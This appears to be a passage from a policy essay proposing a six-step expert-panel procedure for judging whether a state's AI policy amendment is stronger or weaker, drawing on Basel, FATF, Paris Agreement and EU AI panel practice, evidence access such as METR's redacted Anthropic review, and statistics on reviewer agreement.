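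The current round began in 2024 and should take six years, compared with an average of ten for earlier rounds, according to FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*. Malaysia was evaluated early in the round, and RegTech Analyst's *Malaysia clears key FATF hurdles in 2025 AML review* reports notable improvements on both scales. However, the FATF changed its methodology between the rounds, which can change a grade even if nothing in the country has changed.

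Even six years would be far too long for AI. Six years before December 2026, the leading language model was GPT-3.

### Why Paris reviewers may not judge a pledge

The Paris Agreement expects each country's new climate pledge to go beyond its last, but the agreement's expert reviewers do not judge whether it does. The rules governments adopted in 2018, published by the UN's climate body (UNFCCC), require reviews to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive". Reviewers check a country's greenhouse gas inventory, its report on progress towards its pledge, and any support it gives to poorer countries. They may not make political judgements or review whether the pledge or the country's domestic action is adequate.

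The reviewers give no grades either. They recommend a correction when a country fails to meet a mandatory reporting provision and encourage one when the provision is optional. The country can comment on the draft, and the secretariat publishes the final report. A country could therefore pledge less than it did last time and still get a report that asks for no corrections, provided its tables were complete. Outside groups such as Climate Action Tracker are left to point out the weaker pledge.

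Reviewers are just as restrained on smaller questions. Some pledges depend on conditions, such as money from abroad. The UNFCCC's draft *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026) tells teams to rely on the country's own account of whether these conditions were met rather than assess this themselves. The same document describes a more useful practice, in which the secretariat collects difficult questions from reviews, and guidance on them, so that different teams treat similar cases alike.

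Governments have to review the Paris rules by 2028 and could broaden the reviewers' mandate. But the current weak mandate probably helped persuade nearly every country to take part, and an AI agreement would face the same pressure to keep the mandate weak, especially from the United States, which opposes any new oversight body.

A compromise may be possible, because a panel can find that a country's policy is stronger than its last one without judging whether it is strict enough or how it compares with a neighbour's. A government that would never let foreigners judge how ambitious its policy is might accept a check on whether it had kept its own promise.

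### The EU's scientific panel on AI

The EU already has an expert panel on AI, but its job is to advise the AI Office and support enforcement of the AI Act, not to judge the direction of policy change. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets up this scientific panel of up to 60 people. The European Commission chooses the members after an open call, and they serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of these countries. Members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the public can read their declarations of interest.

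The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model, for example because the model poses a specific risk across the EU or belongs under the systemic-risk rules. An alert needs a majority of all members, which is 31 votes if the panel has 60. The AI Office has two weeks to process the alert and can then investigate or close the matter. If the EU raised its compute threshold, alerts would be one way to bring a dangerous model that fell below the new threshold back under the rules.

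The panel helps to enforce the AI Act as it stands and does not rule on whether the law has weakened. Its mandate does not cover amendments such as the Digital Omnibus. Giving it that task would also create a conflict of interest, because the Commission appoints the panel and its chair and proposes most changes to EU law.

### A procedure in six steps

A panel on AI policy could borrow from all of these bodies. It would work from a list of dimensions that states had agreed on in advance, and it should take a few months rather than the year a Basel review takes.

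1. The state files a table of each dimension before and after the change, with its reasons and evidence. It also lists the policy's purposes, quoted from the old law or its last pledge so that it cannot rewrite them to suit the change.
2. The panel checks the table for omissions, asks for missing evidence, and invites comments from developers and critics.
3. Each member ranks every dimension as stricter, unchanged or laxer and says whether the change is material. Members do this alone, before they see anyone else's answers.
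4. After a discussion, the panel votes on whether any dimension became materially stricter and whether any became materially laxer. If only one answer is yes, the dominance rule gives the verdict. If both are no, the policies are equivalent.
5. If both answers are yes, the panel votes on whether the new policy serves each stated purpose better or worse. The policy is stronger if it serves at least one better and none worse, and weaker in the opposite case. If the purposes conflict, or the evidence is too thin to tell, the policies are not comparable.
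6. The state corrects any factual errors in the draft. The panel then publishes one of the four verdicts (stronger, weaker, equivalent or not comparable) with the votes, the reasons and any dissents.

The fifth step lets the panel rank some mixed cases that the dominance rule cannot. Suppose a government requires a shorter safety report from developers but gives its own inspectors direct access to the model. If both provisions are meant to show the government what the model can do, and inspectors learn more from the model than they did from the report, the panel can call the new policy stronger.

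### One amendment from filing to verdict

Suppose the stated purposes of a country's law are to discover a model's dangerous abilities before the public can use it and to limit harm from models already in use. The government amends the law and submits this table to a panel of nine experts.

| Dimension | Before | After | State's claim | Panel's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Unchanged | Unchanged |
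| Testing | Outside test before every release | Outside test of new models only; developers test upgrades themselves | No material change | Laxer |
| Incident reports | From developers | Also from companies that host models | Stricter | Stricter |
| Enforcement | Fines | Fines and the power to suspend a model | Stricter | Stricter |

The government argues that outside testers are overworked and that upgrades rarely add dangerous abilities. The panel asks for the testers' records. In the past two years, the testers examined 30 upgrades and found 3 with a dangerous ability that the developer had missed. At that rate, the new rule would let through about three such upgrades every two years, so the panel treats the loss of outside testing as material.

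Because the case is now mixed, the panel turns to the purposes. The amendment does more to limit harm from models in use, because the authority will hear about more incidents and can suspend a model. But it does less to discover dangers before release, because it does not replace the lost tests. Seven members therefore vote for "not comparable". Two call the policy stronger because they expect the authority to suspend a bad upgrade before it does much damage.

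If the old law had given early discovery priority over everything else, the panel would have had grounds to call the amendment weaker. The facts would be the same, and the different verdict would come from parliament's choice of priority.

Suppose instead that the testers had found nothing in the 30 upgrades. That would be too few tests to prove that testing was unnecessary. If a tenth of upgrades had a hidden dangerous ability, testers would still find none in 30 about 4% of the time (0.9^30), so the records rule out only rates of roughly 10% or more. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1%, the government would need about 300 clean tests. With only 30, the state can't prove that the loss is trivial and its critics can't prove that it is material, so the amendment counts as stronger if the critics have the burden of proof, but not if the state does.

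### Who appoints, who proves and who decides

The existing bodies handle these questions in different ways.

| | Who picks the reviewers | Who supplies the proof | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | Its secretariat, in consultation with the team leader | The country supplies data, and reviewers err on the side of caution | The committee, by consensus if possible |
| FATF | Its president, through the secretariat | The country | A plenary meeting of members |
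| Paris review | The secretariat, mainly from government nominees | The country reports and reviewers check | The review team |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | The panel gives reasons for an alert | The panel on alerts, the AI Office on what to do next |

Basel and FATF reviewers mostly work for governments or public authorities. They understand how rules operate, but they may be lenient because they know their own country will be reviewed too. Academics have less reason to be lenient, though they may know less about enforcement. Many of the people who know most about frontier AI models work for the companies that the policies regulate, and a rule like the EU's excludes them. It seems better to keep them off the panel but question them as witnesses. States could nominate experts to a common list, from which a secretariat would choose each panel. The state under review could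 object only to a conflict of interest.

Under the Paris rules, the same team can't review a country twice in a row. This makes it harder for reviewers and officials to grow too friendly, but a new team may not notice losses that add up over several rounds. The panel's file should therefore include every earlier verdict and the strongest past policy.

The FATF's approach of putting the burden of proof on the state suits AI policy best, because the state and its developers hold most of the evidence. It can be unfair to poor countries, which may have bad records even where their policies are good. To reduce this unfairness, the secretariat could help them collect data. The panel could also ask for proof only when a state claims a material gain or says that a loss is trivial, so states would not have to document unchanged rules.

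Requiring consensus protects a state from a hostile majority, but it also lets a single friendly member block a verdict. The Basel Committee deals with this by publishing minority views in footnotes when it cannot reach consensus. The country under review takes no part in the decision.

Majority voting can also produce a verdict that most members reject. Suppose four of the nine members think that an amendment contains only gains, four think that it contains only losses, and one thinks that it contains both. The panel then votes 5 to 4 that something became stricter and 5 to 4 that something became laxer, so it classifies the amendment as mixed, although eight members think that it isn't. Publishing each member's votes would at least show readers that the experts disagreed about what had changed, rather than agreeing that the amendment contained both gains and losses.

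### Evidence that the public can't see

A panel on AI would need company secrets, such as test results and incident records. In a recent review, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that a reviewer may see much of this information but publish little of it. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews, studied internal data and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

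METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. The company wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors move faster. That is a legitimate worry, but the redactions leave readers to take much of the assessment on trust. This matters more because, as METR acknowledges, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

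Private evidence can also change how close a case looks. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report, where it called a speed-up of more than twofold plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A panel that had seen only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

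METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A panel on national policy should insist on the same terms and refuse to credit a state with a gain based on documents the panel has not seen. A second team could read the full file in confidence and report whether it supports the panel's verdict.

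The EU's rules on access are tighter. A third of the scientific panel's members must back a request for a developer's documents, and the AI Office can refuse it. If the office agrees, only the member leading the task and two contributors may read the documents. On a panel of 60, at least 28 of the 31 votes for an alert could therefore come from people who had not seen the main evidence.

### How far experts agree

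Published grades show little about how much reviewers agree, because a team usually settles on one grade before publication. The two Basel reviewers for each area don't provide an independent check, since the second works mainly from the first one's list.

Better evidence comes from research, where organisers have sent the same work to separate groups of experts. In 2014 NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had two committees assess the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed on 43 of them (26%), and each rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. Both aimed to accept a little under a quarter of the papers, so two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on about 35%.

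Statisticians correct for such chance agreement with a measure called kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the conference it is 1 − 0.26/0.35, or about 0.26. Lutz Bornmann and colleagues combined 48 studies of journal reviewing in 2010 and found an average of only 0.17. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications for medical research grants and found no agreement between reviewers of the same application. All 25 had eventually won funding, though, so they probably differed little in quality.

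These figures are more worrying for close cases than for obvious ones. Most experts would presumably agree that a plain repeal weakens a policy. Panel members would also answer narrower questions than "is this good research?", and they should agree more often on whether a particular duty became laxer. But states would need a panel mainly for amendments that are hard to rank, and a panel with different members might well reverse a 5 to 4 verdict on one of those.

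A larger panel helps if its members make different mistakes. If each of nine members has a 70% chance of answering a factual question correctly, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If they all rely on the same faulty estimate in the state's filing, the majority is no more likely to be right than a single member. Having members rank each dimension on their own and collecting evidence from outside the government makes such shared mistakes less likely.

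A panel could also measure its own agreement by having every member grade the same dozen invented amendments before each round. V-Dem, a project that surveys experts about democracy, uses invented cases this way to find out which experts are stricter than others. If members split evenly over an invented amendment, the definition of the dimension is probably too vague, since an invented case has no hidden facts to disagree about. The panel should fix the definition before applying it to a real law.
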